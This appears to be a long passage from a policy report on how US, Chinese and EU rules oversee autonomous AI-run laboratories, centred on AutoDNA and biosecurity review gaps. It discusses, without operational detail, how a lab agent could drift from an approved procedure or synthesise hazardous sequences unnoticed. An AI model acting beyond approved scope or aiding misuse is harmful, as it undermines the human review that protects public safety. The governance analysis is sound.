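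A few rules apply regardless of who funds the research. Anyone who possesses a pathogen or toxin on the government's "select agent" list must register, and staff with access must pass a federal security check. General safety law also requires employers to protect their workers. These rules cover materials and workplaces, and they place few limits on which experiments researchers can do unless a listed agent is involved.

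### Rules on the models

A second group of measures concerns the AI models that could act as the planner. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which sets up a voluntary arrangement for the most advanced models. The National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" using a classified test of their cyber capabilities, roughly how good they are at attacking and defending computers. Developers can then give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

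The order therefore selects models by their skill at hacking. Under the order's text, a model that was very good at designing biological viruses but mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies further gaps that could open if big developers decline to take part, if the criteria are narrow or if the review is too short to find the risks.

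On June 12, ten days after the administration signed the order, the Department of Commerce imposed a much blunter measure, export controls on Mythos and Fable, the most advanced models of the AI company Anthropic. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes a directive to halt foreign use of the two models, and the Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called it a "chaotic federal ban" on foreigners using Fable. In practice, the public lost access altogether until July 1. An AI scientist that relied on Fable for planning would have lost it partway through an experiment, for reasons unrelated to any hazard in the laboratory. Any laboratory that rents its model should know how its robots will stop safely if the model becomes unavailable.

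The third measure is the White House Accord, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX on September 29, 2026. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) also lists protections against models getting into systems they shouldn't, and a planned ten-person board to oversee AI safety. A government task force followed in October and told the companies to report incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

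The Accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to the deadlines reported in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

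*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms of the Accord as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The pledges remain voluntary, and no date is set for the auditors to finish. Oddly, companies must hire their auditors a month before they need to have any standards to audit against. An early start could be useful if the auditors help to shape the standards, although they would then be judging rules they had helped to write.

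None of the five dated commitments mentions experiments that customers run with a model. The commitments could matter more for the companies' own research agents, which work inside the firms that have promised to set up the monitoring teams.

### One experiment in two laboratories

Suppose an AI scientist is used to find which mutations allow an animal virus to infect human cells. It designs the variants, and a robot makes and tests them. The virus is not on the select agent list. One copy of the system runs in a university laboratory with an NIH grant, and another runs at a privately funded company that has never taken federal research money.

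| Rule | University with an NIH grant | Privately funded company |
|---|---|---|
| NIH guidelines and biosafety committee | Apply | Do not apply, unless the company adopts them or local law requires it |
| Federal dual-use policy | Applies if the work fits its categories | Encouraged only |
| May 2025 suspension of dangerous gain-of-function research | Applies | Does not apply |
| Select agent registration | Only if the virus is listed | Only if the virus is listed |
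| Workplace safety law | Applies, though details vary for public universities | Applies |
| June 2026 framework and the Accord | Address the model's developer | Address the model's developer |

At the university, the scientist would have to tell the biosafety committee and flag the project as possible dual-use research. If the funding agency judged the work to be dangerous gain-of-function research, the suspension would stop it. The company could carry on with the same virus, model and robot. Its federal obligations would mostly concern the safety of its staff, who are few in an automated laboratory.

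The difference is smaller in practice. Many companies follow the NIH guidelines voluntarily because customers, insurers and future partners expect it. Some local governments also require companies to follow them, including Cambridge, Massachusetts, where many biotechnology firms work. A company that joined the Genesis Mission would also face the platform's vetting. Depending on the supplier, either laboratory might also be checked when it ordered DNA.

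Still, automation makes the gap more serious. A private virology project once needed a team of trained people, any of whom could object, resign or call a journalist. A project using an AI scientist and a contract laboratory might need only two or three people. The federal system has long relied on most risky biology taking place in institutions that wanted grants, an assumption that weakens as the cost of doing it elsewhere falls.

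The university's safeguards also have a gap, because they depend on the lead scientist noticing that a project has changed character. Under the dual-use policy, scientists should keep reassessing their work as results come in. That is reasonable for a human team that runs a few experiments a month, but a system that redesigns its experiments every night could enter a restricted category and run several more rounds before anyone reads the log.

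### Voluntary rules or licensing

The administration defends voluntary rules by arguing that American companies lead the world in AI because the government has left them alone. The June order says the United States refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and presents cooperation with industry as the way to deploy secure technology quickly. There is also a practical argument that a voluntary scheme can start within weeks, whereas a statute might take years, and that the government needs the developers' help to test models it did not build. The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit.

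Adam Conner, who leads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that a licensing system has emerged anyway. His evidence is mostly a sequence of events. The export controls hit Anthropic on June 12. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners, saying publicly that the government had requested this. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner reads the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. He accepts that the action itself may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the secrecy and the lack of limits on the President's discretion.

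People with different politics have reached the same view. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, called the June order an involuntary preapproval regime before the end of that month. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* described a series of company-specific interventions without clear rules.

Conner is persuasive on how the system worked that summer. OpenAI had planned an open launch but waited when the government asked it to. But his evidence covers only two companies over a few weeks, and OpenAI might have agreed to a 12-day delay without any threat. "Licensing" may also be too generous a word, because a normal licence comes with published criteria, a decision that the applicant can read and usually a right of appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October,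 Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The outcome of this dispute would have a limited effect on AI scientists. Even a strict licence of this kind would control the release of a model, largely on grounds of cybersecurity. It would not cover the model's work with a virus, so the company in the example could use the model as before once it was released.

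### Proposals for reform

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Congress had three serious bills on frontier AI before it in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator within the Department of Commerce to evaluate advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act goes furthest by requiring developers to get approval before each release. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Conner wants any power to restrict a model to come with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Those conditions would fix much of what is wrong with the present arrangement.

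The Aspen Institute's *Building the Future of Science* (2026) examines the institutions that do and pay for research. It draws on discussions with 47 participants from seven countries in the summer of 2026, and its recommendations cover infrastructure, data governance and privacy, and scientific trustworthiness. The organisers asked reviewers, including current and former officials and legislative staff, whether each draft recommendation gave responsibility to the right body. King's responsibility map would apply the same test within a single laboratory.

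The Aspen Institute wants institutions to address several problems, including how funders should judge proposals that rely on new models and how researchers can keep their work traceable and accountable when those models change quickly. A funder could act on both without waiting for Congress by making grants conditional on an audit trail that records the model's version, the limits that the biosafety committee approved and every time the system reached them. The Department of Energy could add the same condition to its 297 Genesis projects.

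Grant conditions cannot reach the privately funded company, however, and the three bills, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, would regulate its supplier's model but not its laboratory. Besides the strategy for research without federal money, the May 2025 order called for a legislative proposal to fill any gaps in the government's authority. Such a law could attach the duty to the experiment itself, so that both laboratories would need the same approval before the robot started work.

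## AutoDNA in Shanghai and China's ethics review

China requires universities and companies to have an ethics committee review ethically sensitive research, whoever funds it. AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is a good test of how well that system suits AI scientists. "An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular operations", published in Nature in November 2026, describes the laboratory. A user types a request in ordinary language, and AI agents design the experiment, write code for the instruments, run the experiment and analyse the results.

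### How a request becomes an experiment

*An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a preprint about an earlier version of AutoDNA, describes six agents with separate jobs. One plans the experiment, one searches the literature, one tracks the reagents, one suggests explanations for disappointing results, one writes the instrument code, and one schedules and runs it. In the published version, a central planner chooses which of the other agents to use at each stage, according to *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026), a report by the Chinese news service NetEase Tech (网易科技). VnExpress' *Tác nhân AI tự vận hành phòng thí nghiệm sinh học* (2026) reported that the agents run on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

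The laboratory has more than 20 kinds of instrument, each with its own controls. AutoDNA reads the manuals and turns each function into an "atomic service", a single command described in plain language, so that the agents do not have to deal with these details. A pipette has two services, transfer and mix. A thermal cycler, which holds samples at set temperatures, also has two, set temperature and start.

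Wu and colleagues tested how much the services helped by having the model write code for a simple genetic test with and without them. Without the services, the model produced a generic outline that no machine could run. With them, it produced working code for the robotic arm, pipettes, thermal cycler and fluorometer. It also added a step the user hadn't mentioned, capping the tubes before heating them.

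Before the code reaches the real instruments, AutoDNA runs it in a simulation that tracks liquid volumes and checks instrument settings and the positions of tubes and plates. NetEase Tech reports that in one experiment, the simulation caught code that would have read a sample's fluorescence before the sample was in the instrument.

The agents can also change a procedure while the laboratory is running. In a test with three users, the version described in the preprint found that one user's job needed a heater that was in use for another job, so it rewrote the code to use a thermal cycler instead. Sharing the instruments like this cut the total time for the three jobs from 473 minutes to 304. The substitution was sensible, but anyone who had approved the original procedure would have been approving the use of the heater. An approval for a laboratory like this one therefore has to specify which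 substitutions are acceptable.

### The demonstrations

The simplest demonstration used a commercial kit to test for African swine fever virus. AutoDNA mixed the reagents and measured fluorescence at the start and after each of five incubations at 39°C. In a similar test reported in the preprint, the automated and manual procedures agreed on which of eight samples were positive.

A harder task was to improve enzymatic DNA synthesis, which builds a strand by adding one base at a time. The usual measure is the stepwise yield, the share of strands that correctly gain the next base in each step. In the preprint, the agents raised this from 93% to 98% over several rounds by changing the washing buffer, adding a detergent and increasing the concentrations of the enzyme and other ingredients. They then tried a shorter reaction but stopped when the yield fell slightly, because the user had prioritized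 yield over speed. The published figure is 97.8%, about the same as human experts had reported. Since one agent's job was to search the literature, the result is better evidence that the agents can tune a process competently than that they can make discoveries.

In the longest demonstration, AutoDNA encoded a sentence attributed to Stephen Hawking, "Intelligence is the ability to adapt to change", in 78 short DNA strands, synthesised and sequenced them, and recovered the text exactly. The run took about 203.5 hours and 11,382 hardware operations, or about one operation a minute. The preprint defines an operation as one use of an atomic service, and most were probably repetitions of the same synthesis cycle.

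AutoDNA also identified a cancer mutation, KRAS G13D, in a clinical sample. Clinical testing had found the same mutation, according to EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work Across More Than 20 Types* (2026). This match is encouraging, but one sample isn't enough to estimate how often the system would miss a mutation or report a false one. The article also reports a 3.2-fold speed-up when the laboratory ran several procedures at once.

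During the storage run, people still cleared away waste and topped up supplies when the system alerted them. VnExpress reports that they replaced buffer and tubes and added 108 pipette tips. Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* that people also built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results. AutoDNA therefore still depends on on-site experts, even though its user may need no expertise. Turner adds that the demonstrations involved only DNA and RNA, with no manipulation of cells or animals, and that the AutoDNA paper does not establish that a novice could use the system to do dangerous biology.

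### Who should be in the loop

The synthetic biologist Julius Lucks thinks AutoDNA leaves people too small a role. "You set up this operation, and then you're not in the loop," he told Nature's news team, in remarks that Turner quotes. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's makers, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit steps at which a person authorises the work and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

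Chen seems to be describing what AutoDNA would need before wider use, which concedes much of Lucks's point. But having the user approve each step would not be enough. The makers want AutoDNA to serve people without laboratory training, many of whom would lack the competence that King expects of a human approver and could approve steps they were unable to judge. A user with bad intentions would approve everything. Someone else, such as a biosafety officer at the institution that houses the robots, would therefore have to authorise the work.

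The atomic services are a convenient place for that officer's approval gates. The laboratory could let the agents mix, heat and measure freely, but require approval before they synthesise a new sequence or process a sample from a patient. The officer would then see a few requests per project instead of thousands of pipetting commands. Because stopping halfway through a heated reaction could ruin the sample or leave a hazard in the machine, the agents would need to know where in a procedure they can safely pause.

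### Why a simulation cannot detect misuse

James Zou, an associate professor of biomedical data science at Stanford, wrote a commentary that Nature published alongside the paper. He welcomes simulation as a way for agents to find mistakes before an expensive run. He also warns that "operational safety is not the same as biosecurity" and wants laboratories to screen proposed experiments before carrying them out.

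Suppose one user asks AutoDNA to synthesise DNA strands that encode Hawking's sentence, and another asks for strands that contain part of a toxin gene. For both jobs, the robot adds bases from the same four containers, labelled A, C, G and T. The two programs differ only in the number of cycles and the order in which the pipette visits the containers.

If either program includes a step to measure a tube that the robot has not loaded, the simulation reports an error. If both are written correctly, both pass, because their volumes, positions and temperatures are valid. The simulation has no information about what a sequence does inside a cell or why the user wants it. A more accurate simulation would not help, since it would correctly predict that the second program will work.

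A separate screening program could at least read the sequence from the code, because AutoDNA's instructions for synthesis have to specify every base. Ginkgo's design files, by contrast, left out the DNA template. Screening inside the laboratory would be valuable because a laboratory that makes its own DNA places no order for a supplier to check.

For now, the yield limits this risk. At 97.8% per step, about 84% of strands are complete after eight additions, but only about 1% after 200. Many genes are more than a thousand bases long, so a user who wanted a whole gene would probably still have to buy DNA. That protection will weaken as the chemistry improves, and the agents were working partly on improving it.

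Turner wants tests of what users can do with the agents and instruments together, including whether the screening stops prohibited experiments before they run. He also recommends access controls and good records of who authorised the work.

### Ethics review under the 2023 measures

The main Chinese regulation on research ethics took effect on December 1, 2023. Ten bodies issued it, including the Ministry of Science and Technology, the health and agriculture authorities and a committee of the Central Military Commission. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published an English translation, *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025).

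The measures cover research on people, including their biological samples and personal data, research on laboratory animals, and other research that may pose ethical risks to health, the environment or public order. Organisations in the life sciences, medicine or AI must set up an ethics committee if their research involves sensitive areas. The committee needs at least seven members, including experts in the science, people with backgrounds in fields such as ethics and law, and people from outside the organisation.

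AutoDNA's cancer test used a clinical sample, so it falls within the first of these categories. Another demonstration, storing a quotation in 78 short strands of DNA, involves no people or animals and carries little risk, so a laboratory could reasonably conclude that it needs no review. The laboratory makes that first judgement itself, using a risk-assessment method that its own committee has drawn up.

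If the project needs review, the person in charge applies to the committee before the work begins. The application includes the research plan, the possible risks, measures to control them and an emergency plan. The committee normally decides within 30 days, and at least two-thirds of the members present must agree to the decision.

The approval covers the activity set out in the plan, so a closed-loop system can run many experiments under one approval if they all stay within that plan. If a change may have altered the risks, the person in charge must promptly tell the committee, which assesses whether the work should continue. Two committee members can approve a minor modification that leaves the balance of risks and benefits unchanged. Working outside the approved scope is a violation that can lead to penalties.

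Requiring a committee decision for every experiment would be impractical at this pace, because a 30-day review takes more than three times as long as the DNA storage run. But approving a whole project leaves long gaps between reviews. The committee must generally follow up on approved work at least once every 12 months, and can suspend or stop it. In a year of continuous operation, AutoDNA could complete about 43 runs of the same length as the storage run. Between follow-ups, the committee relies on the person in charge to notice when a change matters, and the American dual-use policy has the same weakness.

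The rules are also awkward for a laboratory that serves outside users. The person in charge of the research must apply for ethics review, but AutoDNA's makers want to offer "science as a service", in which the user may know little about the experiment and the laboratory little about the user's purpose. Organisations that work together may recognise each other's reviews. It would be sensible for the laboratory to refuse any sensitive request that arrives without an approved plan, and for its software to check each new procedure against the approved plan.

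### The second review for highly autonomous systems

Some projects need a second review by outside experts. Once its own committee has approved such a project, the organisation applies to a provincial authority or the relevant national ministry. The authority convenes a panel of at least five experts, none of them from the original committee. The panel's opinion needs the support of two-thirds of all its members, and the authority normally replies within another 30 days. Follow-up reviews take place at least every six months.

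The 2023 list contains seven activities. Three involve altering or creating living things: synthesising new species with a significant impact on health, values or the environment, growing animals from embryos that contain human stem cells, and altering the genes of human reproductive cells or early embryos. Another is clinical research on invasive brain-computer interfaces. The last three concern technology that affects people's behaviour or safety:

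- systems that merge people with machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion
- highly autonomous decision-making systems for situations that involve risks to safety or personal health

Highly autonomous systems are on the list, but autonomy alone doesn't trigger the second review. AutoDNA probably counts as highly autonomous, since it plans and runs experiments with little human direction. It is less clear whether its use counts as risky. Its makers could argue that storing text in short strands of DNA endangers nobody, but a panel could answer that the same machine processes clinical samples and that its results might one day influence treatment. The measures don't define "highly autonomous" or list the situations that count as risky, so the organisation's own committee makes the first decision.

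The wording also covers the research and development of such a system but does not mention its use. A university might need a second review to build an AI scientist, while a biologist using the finished system would need one only if the experiment itself was on the list. This is a serious gap because the risk depends on what the system does, and software that is harmless when it works with short DNA strands could be dangerous when it works with a virus.

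### The AI ethics rules of 2025 and 2026

China has since added measures specifically for AI. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and other agencies released a draft for consultation on August 7, 2025 and issued the final version on March 20, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology adopted trial measures for ethical review*. The draft required organisations that create AI systems to set up an ethics committee or outsource the review, according to CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services*. The final rules took effect when issued, and the ministry announced them on April 3, 2026.

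Geopolitechs' unofficial translation, *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, shows that the procedure closely follows the 2023 measures. An AI ethics committee reviews the project plan, normally within 30 days, and follows up at least once a year. An organisation without a suitable committee can use an outside "service centre". The list of work that needs a second review keeps the three technology items from 2023, including highly autonomous systems, and drops the biological ones. Shanghai Jiao Tong answers directly to the Ministry of Education, so it would apply to a national ministry for a second review. A private company in the same city would apply to the local authority.

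The new criteria for reviewers are closer to Lucks's concern. Committees must consider whether users can "control, guide, and intervene in" a system's basic operation, and whether the project has plans for continuous monitoring and emergencies. They must also check for logs detailed enough to trace every stage, which is much of what an audit trail requires.

These criteria would give a committee good grounds to require the pause function and authorisation steps that Chen described, but they do not oblige it to, and they do not specify when a person must approve an experiment. They also refer to control by "users", who in AutoDNA's case may be the people least able to judge what the robots are doing.

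Projects on the list can skip the second review if they already need registration or official approval, as generative AI services do, and that process includes ethical compliance. This avoids duplicate work, but it could leave a gap if officials who specialise in online content assess a system that also runs laboratory equipment.

### The Biosecurity Law

The Biosecurity Law applies whether a person or an AI system designs the experiment. It took effect on April 15, 2021, and the legislature amended it in April 2024, according to NPC Observer's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The provisions below come from the English text of the original law in China Daily's *Biosecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2020).

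The law divides biotechnology research into low, medium and high risk. Medium-risk and high-risk work requires official approval or registration, a risk assessment and an emergency plan, and only an organisation legally established in China may do it. An overseas customer could not rent a laboratory like AutoDNA for such work without a Chinese organisation to take responsibility. Under the law, ministries write the standards and lists that assign particular kinds of research to each risk level, so the law's text alone does not show which level applies to AutoDNA.

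Stricter rules cover disease-causing microbes. A laboratory that works with them must get approval or register, and individuals may not set up such a laboratory or carry out such experiments. Before a high-level laboratory begins an experiment with a highly pathogenic microbe, it must get permission from a health or agriculture department at provincial level or above, and report on the experiments to that department. If AutoDNA moved from testing short pieces of DNA to growing dangerous viruses, this rule would make the largest difference.

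| Rule | Who decides | What needs approval | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 ethics measures | The organisation's ethics committee | The project plan | Generally at least every 12 months |
| 2023 measures, listed activities | The committee, after a panel of outside experts gives its opinion | The project plan | Generally at least every 6 months |
| 2026 AI ethics measures | An AI ethics committee or service centre, with outside experts for listed systems | The AI project plan | Every 12 months, or every 6 for listed systems |
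| Biosecurity Law, medium-risk and high-risk research | The authorities, through approval or registration | The research activity | The organisation must track changes in risk |
| Biosecurity Law, highly pathogenic microbes | A provincial or national health or agriculture department | The experimental work with the microbe | The laboratory reports on its experiments |

The law makes the head of the organisation and the laboratory director responsible for biosecurity in a pathogen laboratory. Neither can blame the software, which settles one entry on King's responsibility map, but the law leaves open who must check each new design before the robot starts.

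China also has rules on sharing genetic data. They originally required an organisation to report to the science ministry before giving foreign organisations information about China's human genetic resources, and since the 2024 amendment it must report to the health authorities instead. AutoDNA uses a Google model, so a laboratory that copied its design and sent patients' sequences to a model hosted abroad could come under this rule. The laboratory could avoid this by running the model inside China or by keeping patients' data away from it.

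### Review in practice

There is little public evidence on how committees apply these rules to autonomous laboratories. By March 31 each year, organisations must report to a national platform on their committees' work and any listed projects. The measures do not require the government to publish these reports, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many projects committees reject or how often they stop one already under way.

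The visible change is mostly the spread of the rules through local governments and universities. In December 2024, Chongqing's science and technology bureau, 重庆市科学技术局 (2024), issued its own guidelines, which add the management, development, supply and use of AI to the activities that need review. Including use is an improvement because it could cover a biologist who uses an AI scientist but did not build it. ShanghaiTech University (上海科技大学) includes both the 2023 measures and the Biosecurity Law in its list of research ethics rules, *科技伦理相关规范和准则* (2026). Researchers can therefore find the rules, but the list doesn't show whether committees apply them well.

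The AI measures are at an earlier stage. In May 2026 the industry ministry launched a pilot programme to work out how the reviews should operate, according to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026). The state news agency names algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI as the ethical problems that prompted the pilot. A committee set up to deal with these problems may have nobody who can recognise a dangerous experiment, because the measures require members with expertise in AI, ethics and law but do not specifically require a biologist.

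The government is also encouraging the research that these committees review. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 puts science and technology first among the areas where China should use AI more, and calls for using AI to speed up scientific discovery. The AI ethics measures also have a chapter on promotion, which provides for standards, training, shared data and extra help for small companies, and the Xinhua report *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) mentions support for innovation in the review process.

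This support could improve oversight. A small laboratory is more likely to seek review if a competent service centre can do it cheaply, and shared tools for checking logs would help committees that lack technical staff. But the support also creates a conflict of interest. The industry ministry both promotes AI and leads its ethical oversight, and the pilot is starting in provinces that host national zones for AI innovation. Provincial authorities also arrange the second review for most organisations, so officials with a stake in attracting AI projects will choose the experts who can reject those projects.

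## The research exemption in the EU AI Act

China puts highly autonomous systems on a list for extra review, while the European Union's AI Act leaves many AI systems built for research outside its scope. The Act's duties do not apply to a system that qualifies for this exemption, whatever organisms or chemicals its robots handle. Lawyers disagree about which systems qualify.

### What the Act leaves out

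Article 2 contains two research exemptions, one for systems and one for work on systems.

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models, along with their output, if their makers "specifically developed" them for scientific research and development and put them into service for that "sole purpose". Putting a system into service means supplying it for first use to the organisation that will operate it, or for the developer's own use. The exemption can therefore cover an AI scientist for as long as it is in use.

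Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on an AI system or model before it is placed on the market or put into service. The exemption covers a company building a commercial chatbot as well as a university, but only until the first release or use. Engineers training and debugging an AI scientist can rely on it. Once the system starts running experiments for its users, only Article 2(6) can keep it outside the Act.

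Recital 25 in the Act's preamble, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains both exemptions. Courts use recitals to interpret a law's articles, but recitals can't override them. This one says that any other AI system used in research stays under the Act, so using a system for science doesn't exempt it unless it was built for science. The recital also mentions "product-oriented research", which gets only the temporary exemption in Article 2(8). The Act defines neither "scientific" nor "product-oriented".

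The exemption in Article 2(8) does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing outside a laboratory or simulated environment. A hospital trying an experimental diagnostic system on patients is one example. If the system is high-risk, Article 60 requires a testing plan, a regulator's approval and, in most cases, the patients' informed consent. An AI scientist working in its own laboratory falls outside the definition, even though its robots handle real chemicals and living cells. The definition assumes that mistakes in a laboratory stay contained, which is more reasonable for software under test than for a machine that could be growing a virus.

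### The 2026 amendment

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act from July 27, 2026. It left Articles 2(6) and 2(8) unchanged, as shown in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the text, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

An amendment to the AI Act postponed the duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. Duties for AI in products that have their own safety laws start on August 2, 2028. The rules on real-world testing have applied since August 2, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The amendment also allowed such testing for more kinds of products, including medical devices.

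### What the exemption is worth

Losing the exemption would add fewer obligations for a typical AI scientist than the legal debate suggests. The Act's heaviest duties on AI systems, including human oversight, apply only to high-risk systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses in biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice, but not in laboratory research.

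A system can also be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. The amendment narrowed the definition of a safety component. Software now counts as one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. According to the amendment's preamble, software meant solely for automation or for optimising performance has no such safety function. A program that picks the next experiment would therefore normally not be a safety component, but one that stops a robot arm when a person reaches in probably would be.

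Even that second program would mostly fall under the EU's machinery regulation, because the amendment moved machinery out of the Act's main regime. The European Commission must add matching AI requirements to that regulation, to apply by August 2, 2028.

The Act places few duties on the operator or provider of an AI scientist that is neither exempt nor high-risk. The operator may not use the system for prohibited practices and must take measures to support AI literacy among staff, a duty that the amendment softened. The provider may have to label the text the system generates. None of these duties requires a person to approve an experiment. The exemption matters more when a system processes patients' samples for diagnosis, or when its developer also supplies a general-purpose model.

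### Four examples

| Example | Does the Act apply? | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| A university's purpose-built AI scientist, used in-house | Probably not | Joint work with companies |
| A commercial general-purpose model inside that AI scientist | Yes to the model, probably not to the system around it | Whether a system built on a general model is "specifically developed" for science |
| A drug company's self-driving laboratory | Unsettled | Whether drug discovery is scientific or product-oriented |
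| A system published with its paper | Possibly, unless the open-source exemption covers it | Whether publication is a commercial activity |

The university has the strongest claim to the exemption, because it built the system for research and uses it for nothing else. In *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, Wernick and Meding (2026) accept that Article 2(6) covers in-house research and direct use by a research collaborator, but they see a problem when the collaborator is a company. In their view, a system fails the "sole purpose" condition if people may also use it for product-oriented research, so the university could lose its exemption because of one commercially useful project.

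Under a more generous reading, the exemption would depend on what the university built the system to do. The Act defines a system's "intended purpose" by the provider's instructions, promotional material and technical documents. A university that wants to rely on this reading should state in those documents that the system is for scientific research, and should require its partners to use it only for that purpose.

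The second example is common in practice. AutoDNA runs on Google's Gemini, and Ginkgo's robots carried out designs by GPT-5. Google and OpenAI did not develop these models specifically for science, so the Act still applies to them. Their providers' duties include technical documentation and, for the most capable models, assessing and reducing systemic risks. The EU's code of practice for such models lists help with biological and chemical weapons among those risks. The Act therefore addresses biosecurity most directly through the model's provider, which will usually know little about a particular experiment.

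It is harder to say whether the AI scientist built around the model is exempt. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, points out that Article 2(6) exempts "AI systems or AI models". The word "or" suggests that a system built for science could qualify even if the model inside it does not. Pistillo circulated this analysis as a memorandum in December 2025 and revised it in May 2026 as a chapter of a legal commentary, in which another chapter takes a different view. The objection to Pistillo's reading is that most of the system's abilities come from a model made for general use, so its builders may have developed only the instructions and connections specifically for science. Pistillo's reading fits the wording better, but a university that only asked a commercial chatbot to plan experiments could hardly claim the exemption, because it would have built nothing.

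The drug company's self-driving laboratory is the most difficult of the four cases. Recital 25 contrasts scientific research with product-oriented research "regarding AI systems or models", and this company's product is a drug. If the contrast covers only research aimed at AI products, drug discovery can be scientific research even if the company hopes to profit from it. Some would apply the contrast to research aimed at any product, in which case the Act would apply to the laboratory once it started work.

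Pistillo turns to REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which treats the two kinds of research separately. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research relates to developing a product or further developing a substance, for example by scaling up production in a pilot plant. Pistillo draws two tests from this, the scale of the work and its purpose. For a drug company the tests conflict, because a robot that dispenses microlitres easily meets the test of scale, but the work has a commercial purpose. REACH doesn't appear to specify which test should prevail.

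Article 2(8) would exempt the company only while it was building and testing its laboratory. The end of testing is hard to identify in a self-driving laboratory, since the system keeps learning from every round of experiments. The company could describe months of useful drug screening as further testing of the software. A regulator would probably answer that the laboratory entered service when the company began relying on its results.

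In January 2026, Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* reported that stakeholders wanted clarity on the Act's research exemptions, particularly for pre-clinical research and medical products. The European Commission promised to make clarifying them a priority in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

The fourth example involves a condition that researchers can easily miss. Article 2(6) refers to putting a system into service but not to placing it on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Wernick and Meding conclude that a team could lose the exemption by uploading its system to a site such as GitHub or Hugging Face. Offering the system for free would not preserve the exemption, because the Act also covers free supply. A company that sold an AI scientist only to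 research laboratories would also lose the exemption under this reading.

The dispute is about the meaning of "commercial activity". The Commission's guide to EU product rules, which Pistillo cites, describes this as providing goods in a business-related context. Non-profit bodies can also meet that description, depending partly on how regularly they supply the product. A doctoral student who uploads code once with a paper is far from meeting it, but a university that maintains a popular tool with company sponsors is closer.

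Many teams could also rely on Article 2(12), which exempts systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules in Article 50. The last exception could apply to an AI scientist that writes its own papers, because Article 50 requires providers to mark AI-generated text in a machine-readable form. A team might restrict its system to research use to show a purely scientific purpose, but under the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models, a research-only licence does not count as open source.

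### Research inside AI companies

Article 2(6) also matters for AI systems that do AI research inside the companies that build them, where outsiders can see few of the risks. Pistillo finds good arguments that the Act covers internal deployment. Its definition of "putting into service" expressly includes supply for the provider's own use in the EU. The Act also covers anyone in the EU who uses an AI system professionally, and foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU. A developer that runs a research agent in California could therefore come under the Act if its staff in Paris used the results.

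The Act applies less easily to models than to systems, since it regulates a general-purpose model only when someone places it on the market. To bring models under the Act, Pistillo relies on Recital 97, which treats a model as being on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An agent that does research needs tools, memory and access to computers, so its developer will almost always have built such a system. The same recital, though, excludes models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could invoke this exclusion for an agent that tests speculative ideas, but less convincingly for one that helps to train next year's commercial model.

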